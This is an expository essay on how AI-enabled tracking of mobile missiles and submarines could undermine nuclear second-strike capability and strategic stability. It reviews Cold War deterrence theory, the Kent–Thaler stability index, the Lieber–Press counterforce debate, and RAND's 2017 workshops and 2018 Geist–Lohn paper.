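# AI and Nuclear Strategic Stability: The Research of 2017 to 2020 and Its Place in AI Governance

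## How a nuclear balance can become unstable without any malfunction

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race for arms. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at the RAND Corporation (an American non-profit research organisation with long ties to the US Air Force), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and several universities studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect strategic stability. They argued that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if every system worked as intended and nobody meant harm. Their main reason was that AI might help a state find the weapons its rival relies on for retaliation. Most of the theory behind this argument dates from 1958 to 1960.

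### Deterrence and the second strike

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) defines deterrence as threatening to retaliate so that an adversary decides against attacking a state or its allies. The threat depends on having weapons left to carry it out after an attack. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which starts a nuclear war, from a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's attack. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other's society with a second strike. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, which Geist and Lohn point out was a condition both governments hoped to escape rather than a strategy.

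Many Western commentators of the 1950s thought the nuclear balance would stay stable on its own. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make attack a folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater, the chance of one surviving the attack would be about one in a million. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, and a peacetime count of weapons is a poor guide to that ability. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force: it has to run safely and affordably for years, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have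 sheltered or evacuated. The attacker can look for the weakest of the six and choose when to strike.

Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, to reduce the damage that retaliation will do. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), retired US Air Force general Glenn Kent ranked the targets by how much an attacker would gain from striking them. Submarines in port rank highest, followed by bombers on the ground and then missiles in hardened silos. The areas of sea and sky where submarines patrol and bombers have already scattered rank lowest, because the attacker does not know where to aim. Better sensors and analysis could change this part of the ranking.

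Nuclear forces can survive an attack through hardening, concealment or numbers. Hardening, as in a concrete and steel missile silo, worked until missiles became accurate. Geist and Lohn explain that the United States, Russia and China turned to concealment as a result, putting weapons on submarines and on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Concealment works only as long as the enemy's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), meaning its sensors and analysis, cannot find and follow the weapons.

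A larger force is harder to destroy because the attacker must use more weapons. In one of Kent's notional cases, a Soviet warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying an American silo, so a thousand warheads sent against a thousand silos leave 300 intact. A second thousand would leave about 90, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, judged a treaty limit on missiles by how many would be left after a first strike. By that standard, a higher limit can be better than a lower one. Wohlstetter noted, however, that building and running one more bomber base costs the defender far more than one more weapon costs the attacker.

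### Three kinds of stability that pull against each other

Geist and Lohn divide strategic stability into three kinds. First-strike stability holds when no state can attack without expecting devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a crisis does not itself push leaders to escalate. Arms race stability holds when neither side sees a way to exploit an advantage or close a gap by building more weapons.

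A government can't maximise all three at once. Automatic retaliation is ideal against a surprise attack, since the attacker gains nothing by killing the leadership or cutting its communications. In a crisis, Geist and Lohn write, the same arrangement is "a recipe for disaster", because both sides are moving nuclear forces to send signals and either may misread the other. The Soviet Union reportedly faced this choice late in the Cold War. It considered a system that would have fired surviving missiles by itself if it lost contact with the political leadership, but seems to have settled for one that kept a human in the loop.

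Launch under attack is a milder case of the same trade-off. Under this policy, a state fires its missiles on warning of an attack, before they can be destroyed. Vulnerable silos then matter less, but leaders must decide quickly, based on a warning that may be wrong, as a Soviet one was in 1983. Geist and Lohn thought that Russia was moving toward this policy. Russia had meant to scrap its big silo-based missiles and rely on mobile launchers. Then it began to worry that the United States could find the launchers, and it went back to investing in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which would probably not survive a pre-emptive attack unaided. Each step makes sense as a way of guaranteeing retaliation, but together they put Russian leaders under more pressure to fire early.

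Kent found several conflicts of this sort, some of them awkward for supporters of arms control. If both sides already have plenty of weapons that the other cannot target, building more does nothing to first-strike stability, though Kent conceded that an arms race would harm relations in other ways. Cutting weapons can make things worse. A treaty that reduces the number of submarines without raising the share at sea removes the very weapons that would have survived. Even some kinds of cheating would help, because missiles in unknown places are missiles nobody can target. (Kent and his colleagues chose not to emphasise that one.)

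Kent also held that putting forces on alert early in a crisis is stabilising. Submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy, so the other side has less to gain by attacking. Geist and Lohn lean toward the opposite view, warning that moving nuclear forces in a crisis raises the chance of inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts have unintended effects on the opponent. Both views can be right, because Kent was measuring what an attacker would gain, while Geist and Lohn were considering how a frightened government might interpret what it saw.

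Some of this disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, which defined none of them. For Kent, first-strike stability was the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves. The rest was stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which he did not think anyone could quantify. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats first-strike stability as the essence of strategic stability, and expects a state's confidence in its second-strike capability to determine how much risk it will take with AI.

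### When striking first begins to pay

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) describes a leader who can strike or wait. Suppose the leader's country loses L1 if it strikes first, L2 if the rival strikes first, and nothing if neither side strikes. The leader believes the rival will strike with probability q.

Striking costs L1. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits and L2 if it doesn't, so the expected loss from waiting is q × L2. Striking first is the smaller loss when

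q × L2 > L1, or q > L1/L2.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If the rival has a secure second strike, hitting it first saves very little, so L1 might be 90 and L2 100. The threshold is then 0.9, and the leader will wait unless almost certain that an attack is coming. Now suppose that better tracking lets the leader's forces find and destroy most of the rival's mobile launchers before they fire. Retaliation would then do less damage, so L1 drops to 30 and the threshold falls to 0.3. No machine has failed and nobody has become more aggressive, but a one-in-three suspicion of attack is now enough to make a nuclear first strike the less bad choice for a leader who would still much prefer peace.

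The rival can make the same calculation. It knows that its opponent's threshold for striking has dropped, so it raises its own estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose both sides have acquired the tracking technology, both thresholds are 0.3, and each side puts the chance of an attack at 0.2. Both wait. Then an ambiguous radar reading, which would hardly have mattered at a threshold of 0.9, leads one government to raise its estimate to 0.25. The other guesses that this has happened, sees that its opponent is now very close to striking, and raises its own estimate above 0.3.

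Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears enlarges a small initial probability of attack. He asked whether two rational players who were well aware of their predicament could still fall victim to it. Kent's RAND memoir quotes Schelling as saying that a potent incentive to start a total war is "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Ellsberg thought the interaction mattered most when both critical risks were low.

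Schelling warned that too great a capacity to strike an enemy by surprise may induce that enemy to strike first. Ellsberg's example was a proposal of the time to station unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, but they would be useful in an American first strike. They would therefore lower the critical risk on both sides, even though they appeared to add to deterrence. Ellsberg preferred measures that protect the retaliatory force without making it much better at striking first, such as missile submarines and hardened or mobile missiles.

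### Kent and Thaler's index

Kent and David Thaler built a fuller version at RAND in the 1980s. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, published in 1989, they treated stability as a matter of what each superpower believes the other is motivated to do. Kent's memoir sets out the arithmetic. A side's cost in a nuclear war is the share of its own "value" that the enemy destroys (its population, war industry, forces for regional wars and national leadership), plus a discounted amount for whatever it fails to destroy on the other side:

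C(A) = D(A) + λ × (1 − D(B))

Here D is the share destroyed, and Kent set λ at 0.3, on the view that governments care more about limiting damage to themselves than about inflicting it. If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79. The index then compares the cost of going first (C1) with the cost of going second (C2), for both sides together:

Index = (C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union)

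A value of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first. A value of 0 means that at least one side could fight the war without any loss to itself.

Kent counts the absence of war as zero, as in the simple example, so each ratio in the index is Ellsberg's critical risk with a more careful measure of loss. The index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. When both thresholds are 0.9, the index is 0.81, and it falls to 0.27 if one side's threshold drops to 0.3.

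The more careful measure shows something that the simple one misses. The following example applies Kent's formula to invented figures. Two equal rivals, A and B, have secure forces, and whoever strikes first loses 70 per cent of its value while the victim loses 80 per cent. A then learns to track B's launchers, so that B's retaliation would destroy only 10 per cent of A's value.

| | Both forces secure | A can track B's launchers |
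|---|---|---|
| A's cost if A strikes first | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| A's cost if B strikes first | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B's cost if B strikes first | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B's cost if A strikes first | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| A's threshold | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| B's threshold | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Index | 0.73 | 0.13 |

A's threshold falls sharply. B's falls too, although B would suffer the same damage as before, because B may lose the ability to retaliate if it waits. A technical advance on one side therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to strike first. Because the index multiplies the ratios, it doesn't show which side has the incentive. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 give about the same result as two of 0.52, even though in the first case one side has a much stronger incentive than the other. Kent used the index to compare alternative forces and drew no conclusions from its absolute level.

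Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability between the superpowers given their forces at the time, and thought that the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than how many there were. But Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode first-strike stability.

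In a notional example in the memoir, each side has a defence that can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, its defence stops all 3,800 warheads the United States has left to retaliate with. If the Soviet Union waits and the United States strikes first, the Soviet missile force survives intact, but the Soviet Union has given up its only chance of escaping missile attack. Because the defences work perfectly, the Soviet Union has a reason to strike first. Kent called this "conditional survival", meaning that a country survives only if it strikes first.

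### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most important assumption is that peace involves no loss. A leader who is losing a conventional war, or expects to fall from power, sees waiting as a loss too. In Ellsberg's general formula, if peace itself involves a loss of L0, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). An L0 of 20 lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.875 when forces are secure. When they are vulnerable, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.125, so vulnerability and a bad crisis are much more dangerous together than either is alone.

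The model also has only two players, though nine states now have nuclear weapons, and only two moves, with no limited strikes, negotiation or conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It assumes that leaders calculate. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that leaders who reasoned their way to a first strike would mostly do so out of desperation and fatalism. Ellsberg allowed for impulsive decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates, and offered his scheme as a way to ask useful questions, not to produce answers. These limits don't make the danger smaller. Desperate leaders may well act on a probability lower than 0.3, and a secure second strike is still the best reason for them to wait.

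Scholars of AI governance call this kind of risk structural because it comes from how a technology changes people's incentives, even when the technology works and nobody misuses it.

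## The 2017 claim that computing had exposed nuclear forces to attack

Ellsberg and Schelling worked out what might happen if a state could destroy its rival's means of retaliation. A state has to find hidden weapons before it can destroy them, and the United States spent much of the Cold War trying to find its rival's. Most civilian analysts thought this was close to hopeless. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, drew on declassified histories and officials' recollections to argue that the analysts were wrong.

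### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

Outside experts had made the same mistake before. In the 1950s most RAND strategists believed the United States could not locate even Soviet air bases. Their colleagues Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, whose security clearances gave them access to the intelligence, knew that it routinely did so. One intelligence project had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union. In 1960 Marshall complained that RAND kept appearing before Air Force audiences as "a set of babes in the woods".

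The US Navy next turned to tracking Soviet submarines. It laid a network of underwater microphones that used a layer of the ocean where sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The network gave a submarine's rough position, and a quiet American attack submarine or a patrol aircraft then closed in. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American submarines trailed some of these boats for an entire patrol, and in 1970 alone they collided with the boats they were following at least three times.

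For several years Soviet leaders did not know how exposed their submarines were. A force that relies on concealment can become vulnerable almost overnight without its owner noticing. In Ellsberg's terms, a secret tracking capability at first lowers the critical risk only for the side that has it, and the other side's critical risk falls once it learns the secret. The Soviet navy learned of the problem in the late 1960s and took more than a decade to fix it, with quieter submarines and longer-range missiles that could reach the United States from defended waters near home. The US Navy kept hunting the submarines in those waters too. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that it could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. The records needed to check his judgment remain classified.

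The hunt on land became more important in 1985, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on road-mobile launchers. That July a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme for attacking such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. The State Department's documentary history includes the Pentagon's first report back, with a covering memo by Douglass of the National Security Council, titled *Relocatable Targets*. The Pentagon described the current ability to attack these targets as "limited" and saw no quick fix. One plan was for B-52 crews to search known SS-25 operating areas by eye, in daylight. Douglass noted that two officials had privately admitted they were embarrassed by how vague the report was.

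A mobile missile travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and Long and Green infer that American satellites picked up some of the convoy's radio traffic. But a sighting is useful only if planners can act on it before the launcher moves. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 8 kilometres in that time, and it can go farther while the Minuteman missiles are in flight. Planners would therefore have had to cover a large area with warheads.

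The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the late 1980s tried to speed up this step with expert systems, the AI of the day, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The systems were meant to turn reconnaissance into plans for nuclear strikes on mobile missiles. The idea of using AI to threaten a rival's second strike is therefore about thirty years older than the research of 2017 to 2020.

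It is hard to say how well any of this would have worked. Censors blacked out the two pages of the National Security Agency's history that cover its part in the hunt for mobile missiles. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike could have succeeded at any given date. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected sceptics to object to how often they rely on words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have".

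Sceptics can also point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green consider it a poor guide. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the crews received orders by courier and landline, and pilots took few risks to stop a missile with a conventional warhead. Couriers would be a slow way to run a nuclear force, which has to be able to retaliate. These distinctions are fair and explain the failure, but they don't show that a hunt for nuclear launchers would succeed.

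### Accuracy against hardened silos

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), political scientists at Georgetown and Dartmouth, generalized from this history to argue that all three ways of protecting nuclear forces were weakening. The computer revolution had produced missiles accurate enough to defeat hardening and sensors that were eroding concealment, while arms cuts since the Cold War had left fewer targets to destroy. AI has a very small part in the argument. It appears in a list of products of the computer revolution, alongside guidance systems, sensors and data processing, and none of their models includes an AI system. Geist and Lohn gave AI a much larger role a year later.

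The evidence on accuracy is the strongest. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. For 2017 the article gives 80 per cent for the W88, the larger of the two submarine warheads, while Lieber and Press's Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 per cent. The gap probably comes from the missile's assumed reliability. A modern warhead almost never misses unless something malfunctions, so its chance of destroying the silo is roughly the missile's reliability. Analysts traditionally assume 80 per cent reliability, but Lieber and Press think 90 per cent is more realistic.

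If each warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo, and the attacker sends n warheads at each of 200 silos, the expected number of survivors is

200 × (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per warhead | One per silo | Two per silo | Three per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (1985) | 182 | 166 | 151 |
| 80% (2017, article) | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% (2017, policy brief) | 20 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which was not true in the Cold War. Warheads aimed at the same silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion would destroy the next warhead. But six to eight seconds after a ground-level explosion, a debris cloud forms that destroys anything flying through it and takes about twenty minutes to settle, so there was time for only two warheads. A near miss was the worst outcome for the attacker because it left the silo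 intact and the cloud shielded it from later warheads. Now that warheads either hit or fail to arrive, a third shot is worth taking.

Other improvements help the attacker. If a missile malfunctions after launch, crews can quickly assign its target to another missile. A new fuse measures how far a warhead has strayed from its path and adjusts the height of the explosion accordingly, which made the smaller W76 warhead effective against silos. The United States reportedly had 384 W88s and 768 W76s in 2016, so the fuse roughly tripled the number of submarine warheads suited to attacking silos. Attacking 200 silos, about the size of Russia's silo force, with two warheads each takes 400 warheads. In the paper's model, such an attack using W76s with the new fuse leaves one silo standing.

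Lieber and Press stress that these results come from a model, and they name launch under attack among the things it leaves out. That omission matters a great deal for silos, because Russia may launch its missiles before the incoming warheads arrive, and greater accuracy adds to the pressure on Russian leaders to do so.

Accuracy could also reduce the number of people killed in a first strike. A small warhead exploding high enough to avoid sucking up debris produces little fallout, but it has to explode very close to a hardened target to destroy it. "The New Era of Counterforce" uses Pentagon software to compare two attacks on five imaginary sites in North Korea. Ten W88 warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty bombs of 0.3 kilotons each, exploding in the air, would kill about as many people as a conventional operation, provided that the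 sites were outside cities. The lower death toll might lead a leader to consider a strike they would otherwise never order.

### Sensors against hidden launchers

Lieber and Press modelled an American-led hunt for mobile missiles on North Korea's roads. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and newer data processing lets them detect moving vehicles. If the United States and its allies pooled their twenty military and intelligence radar satellites, usable passes would be as little as 24 minutes apart. A typical pass would reveal about 90 per cent of the road network.

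Drones fill the gaps. Four drones flying 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously, while mountains would hide much of the rest. Four stealthy drones inside the country could identify vehicles along 84 per cent of the roads if each were allowed five minutes to reach a suspected launcher. Together, the two groups could cover 97 per cent.

That figure measures how much road the drones could see. Even if it were also the chance of finding any one launcher, and North Korea had twenty, the chance of finding all of them would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, so an attacker would have nearly even odds of missing at least one. The attacker would also have to tell launchers from decoys and protect the drones. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, pointed out that the paper concedes in a footnote that its results do not carry over directly to countries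 as large as Russia or China. Ludvik added that great powers have considered disarming smaller nuclear states in past crises but have never done it.

Lieber and Press expected jammers, decoys and anti-satellite weapons, but thought that the hunters would usually stay ahead because they tend to be richer and the hider has to defeat every sensor at once. Many defences also create a new weakness. For example, a crew that keeps radio silence is harder to find, but also harder for its commanders to reach with an order to fire. In a 2018 letter to *Physics and Society*, a publication of the American Physical Society, the physicists Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press had listed trends favouring the hunters without a matching analysis of the hiders. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, and said that rich countries would find them easier to afford.

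### The case for counterforce and against further cuts

In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press warned that "Further nuclear arms reductions could be destabilizing", because treaties reduce the number of targets while conventional missiles, missile defences and submarine-hunting forces keep improving. Much of the arms control literature draws nearly the opposite lesson, treating a vulnerable second strike as a reason for restraint. The arithmetic partly supports Lieber and Press. If both sides halve their forces, an attack with 200 warheads on 100 silos leaves one surviving silo instead of two, and the treaty does not limit the non-nuclear weapons aimed at that silo. Schelling's old standard for a missile treaty likewise counts what would be left after an attack.

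They also favoured keeping American counterforce options open. A state losing a conventional war to the United States might use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate, and in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) they called it reckless to face such an enemy without the means to disarm it. They accepted that counterforce weapons could provoke arms races and tempt either side to strike first. Their deciding reason was that the United States would build better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, so holding back on counterforce would sacrifice options for little gain.

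That last step is weaker than the rest. A government that buys drones for conventional war decides separately how many accurate warheads to deploy, which fuses to fit and whether to rehearse attacks on a rival's launchers. Restraint in those decisions could reassure an opponent. It is also possible to accept the diagnosis without accepting the remedy. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms reduction treaty for the United States, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors and big data analysis were making submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable, and looked for ways to deal with the danger. Lieber and Press themselves later considered alternatives to counterforce. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they suggested that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, as part of a rethink that might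 avert a new arms competition.

### The dispute over submarines

The article contains no model of submarine detection. It relies on the Cold War record and a list of promising technologies, such as underwater drones and seabed sensors, and the authors admit that the outcome is too uncertain to predict with confidence. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that this is not a technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. Advances in listening and data processing helped the United States track noisy Soviet boats, but physics limits how much similar advances can help against quiet ones.

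They argued that any serious assessment has to start with the maximum distance at which a hunter can hear the submarine, because that distance determines how closely the hunter must follow and how much ocean each listening device can cover. The best public estimate they had for the noise of an American Ohio-class submarine dated from the 1980s and ran from 90 to 110 decibels. If sound spreads equally in all directions and nothing else changes, that 20-decibel difference changes the detection distance tenfold and the area covered a hundredfold.

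Lieber and Press had already answered a similar objection in March 2018, when the physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote that nothing in their article threatened missiles deep in the ocean. They replied that the United States had at times during the Cold War trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and that new American boats would have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China develop over the next 30 to 40 years. These points are reasons not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but neither includes a detection range, and Snyder and Pelopidas have the stronger argument about American submarines.

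Safe American submarines would not be enough to keep a crisis stable, however. Lieber and Press thought Russian and Chinese submarines were more vulnerable, given the American lead in undersea warfare. As in the earlier example of A and B, one vulnerable force is enough to give both sides a stronger reason to strike first. Even suspicion might make a crisis somewhat less stable. Long and Green imagine leaders who have watched a rival work for years on finding their missiles, and who wonder why it would do so if it thought a first strike irrational.

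## RAND's workshops and 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war

Lieber and Press had listed AI among the things that better computers had made possible. In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation held workshops where nuclear specialists and AI researchers considered what AI might do to the nuclear balance by 2040. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist with a doctorate in Russian history, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, drew on the discussions to write "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?" RAND published the paper in April 2018 and funded it from gifts and its own income.

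Geist and Lohn examined two uses of AI, tracking a rival's mobile missile launchers and advising leaders on escalation during a crisis. The advisory system is dangerous mainly when its advice is wrong, but the tracking system can make war more likely even when it works as intended. It may also do so when it doesn't work, if the rival believes it does.

### Three workshops

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organisers thought that the future of world politics was easier to predict than the future of AI, so they began with four scenarios in which nuclear rivalries had become worse:

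- Russia gains a large lead over the United States in strategic weapons after the New START treaty collapses.
- China builds up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeds.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

Participants filled in the details of each side's forces and looked for uses of AI that might interest these governments. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably destabilise a future standoff, but they also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. Because the scenarios assumed a standoff, the group judged how AI might affect one and said little about how likely one was.

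The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could allow a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to make convincing fakes by trying to fool another. The group thought that nearly all machine learning systems could be fooled this way, so a state could use the same techniques to hide its launchers.

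The San Francisco participants also disagreed about AI advice in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted decisions to stay under strictly human control, and others thought that was unrealistic. On arms control, they seemed to agree that AI was too different from nuclear technology for the same treaties and norms to work. Several AI researchers thought it might be possible to control AI through its hardware. They expected the shortage of skilled people to end and training data to matter less, which would leave hardware as the bottleneck, and only a few factories made the graphics processors that AI depends on. Many of the other participants doubted that anyone could build a system of control on this.

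Fifteen people attended the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. When asked how they would stop an enemy from using AI to find American forces, they suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI. They reached no consensus on using fakes to deceive the AI, possibly because most didn't know the methods. Most were also sceptical of arms control for AI itself, and some thought it would require extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. One subgroup proposed an AI system that would monitor a treaty and rule on violations with no human involved.

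The workshops are weak evidence about the future. The participants were few and remain anonymous, and Geist and Lohn report no votes or probabilities. They also warn that the AI researchers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have included too few people who doubted AI's importance. The paper's arguments are more useful than the experts' broad agreement with them.

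### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. The Complacents thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to upset the nuclear balance, even by 2040. They expected data to be scarce and decoys to work. They also thought that judging when a crisis was about to escalate was such a broad task that a computer better at it than people would have to be better than people at nearly everything.

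The Alarmists expected AI to expose nuclear forces that are safe today, or wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. Some had worked on earlier attempts to write algorithms for related purposes, and the results had made them uneasy.

The Subversionists concentrated on how easily an adversary can fool an AI system. This can help stability, because a government that is confident it can fool its rival's tracking system can again trust its own launchers to survive an attack. It can also harm stability, because a government may think it can attack and escape retaliation if it is confident of fooling its rival's early warning system.

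The paper also describes four possible futures for AI. Progress might stall in an "AI winter", although research kept advancing through the historical AI winters, when funding dried up. Progress might instead continue in small steps, jump ahead and then stop at some limit, or produce a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses people intellectually. Geist and Lohn concentrated on steady progress and the limited jump, because either would lead to AI that is better than people at some tasks and still makes mistakes. They set the other two aside as having little to do with nuclear strategy. In their view, a stall would leave things much as they were, while a superintelligence would either save humanity from nuclear war or destroy it by one of many methods.

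The reasoning about superintelligence leaves out the years before such a machine exists, when a government might fear that a rival was about to build one. By the paper's own logic, a feared capability can be as disruptive as a real one. RAND researchers now take very advanced AI more seriously. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, consider it plausible that AI will match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, which is within the period the workshops discussed. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists a 2025 publication on what even superintelligent computers can't do. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), including Geist, argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs enough stability among competing powers before it can learn to live safely with AI.

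### How many warheads it takes to hit one launcher

Even if an AI system has solved the tracking problem and an attacker knows exactly where a mobile launcher is when firing a missile at it, the launcher can keep moving until the missile arrives. The attacker therefore has to cover a whole circle around the launcher's last known position with explosions.

Geist and Lohn took their figures from a RAND model that accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons, and the distance at which each weapon's explosion can destroy a launcher. If the warheads take ten minutes to arrive, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton W88s or five 100-kiloton W76s to cover a single launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles are enough if the attacker fires them from close by, and even conventional weapons might be enough from only a few minutes' flight away.

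The model is the work of Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, and the paper's endnote describes it as unpublished. Outsiders can see the results on a chart but can't check the assumptions. A much simpler calculation shows why time is so important. Let v be the launcher's speed, t the time since the attacker last knew its position, and r the weapon's kill radius. Suppose that the weapon destroys any launcher within that radius and none outside it, which *Notes on Firing Theory* calls a "cookie cutter" weapon. The launcher could be anywhere in an area of π(vt)², and each warhead covers πr². Ignoring overlap, the number of warheads is at least

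n = π(vt)² / πr² = (vt/r)²

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour and a kill radius of 4 kilometres.

| Time since last known position | Distance the launcher can travel | (vt/r)² | Minimum warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 2.8 | 3 |
| 22 minutes | 14.7 km | 13.4 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 25 | 25 |
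| 40 minutes | 26.7 km | 44.4 | 45 |

Because the time is squared, tripling it multiplies the number of warheads by nine. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine late in the Cold War, relied on the same effect. It argued that even if Soviet forces knew where every American mobile missile was when they fired, they could not be sure the missiles would still be there thirty to forty minutes later.

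The simple formula gives the same answer as RAND for the W88, three warheads, but partly by luck. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so covering the whole ten-minute circle in the table would take six warheads. Three would be enough only if the launcher travelled no faster than about 28 kilometres an hour. RAND may have assumed a slower launcher or accepted a small chance of missing it.

AI can find the launcher and shorten the delay before firing, but it can't make the missile fly faster. By the estimate mentioned earlier, retargeting ten Minuteman missiles in 1988 took just under 12 minutes. With a ten-minute flight, the total is about 22 minutes, which requires at least 14 warheads per launcher. If software removed the delay completely, the minimum would fall to three, which is still a lot when there are many launchers. At that rate, the 384 W88s that the United States reportedly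 had in 2016 would cover 128 launchers, leaving none for silos.

An attacker who wants to do better has to get closer. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 45 kilometres in three minutes, so the aircraft or drone that launches it has to be very close to the target. Geist and Lohn thought a rival would be extremely alarmed to see such forces gathering around its borders, and might feel it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker would also be under pressure, because its chance to strike would last only minutes.

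Conventional weapons could make matters worse, because a threat to attack launchers without using nuclear weapons is easier to believe and therefore more useful for coercion. The threatened government might give in, but it might also fire its missiles before it lost them, retaliate after a failed strike, or use nuclear weapons by accident in the confusion of a crisis.

Geist and Lohn's remedy was a verifiable agreement not to base or deploy such weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Its great advantage is that inspectors would look for aircraft and missiles instead of software. But a limit on nearby bases would add little protection for a launcher deep inside Russia, because a weapon 45 kilometres away would already be in Russian airspace. It would help North Korea more, since much of the country is close to a coast or a border. Missiles that receive new coordinates in flight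 could also get around the agreement. RAND's chart measures flight time from the last update, and it includes a Minuteman III that receives an update in flight. Geist and Lohn expected the guidance needed for the final approach to remain very difficult, though not impossible.

### Why a tracker may not have to work

The paper's best-known argument is that a tracking system is destabilising if the rival merely thinks it works. Leaders decide whether to strike based on what they believe, and they can't inspect the other side's software. As Geist put it in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), people who think they will lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers".

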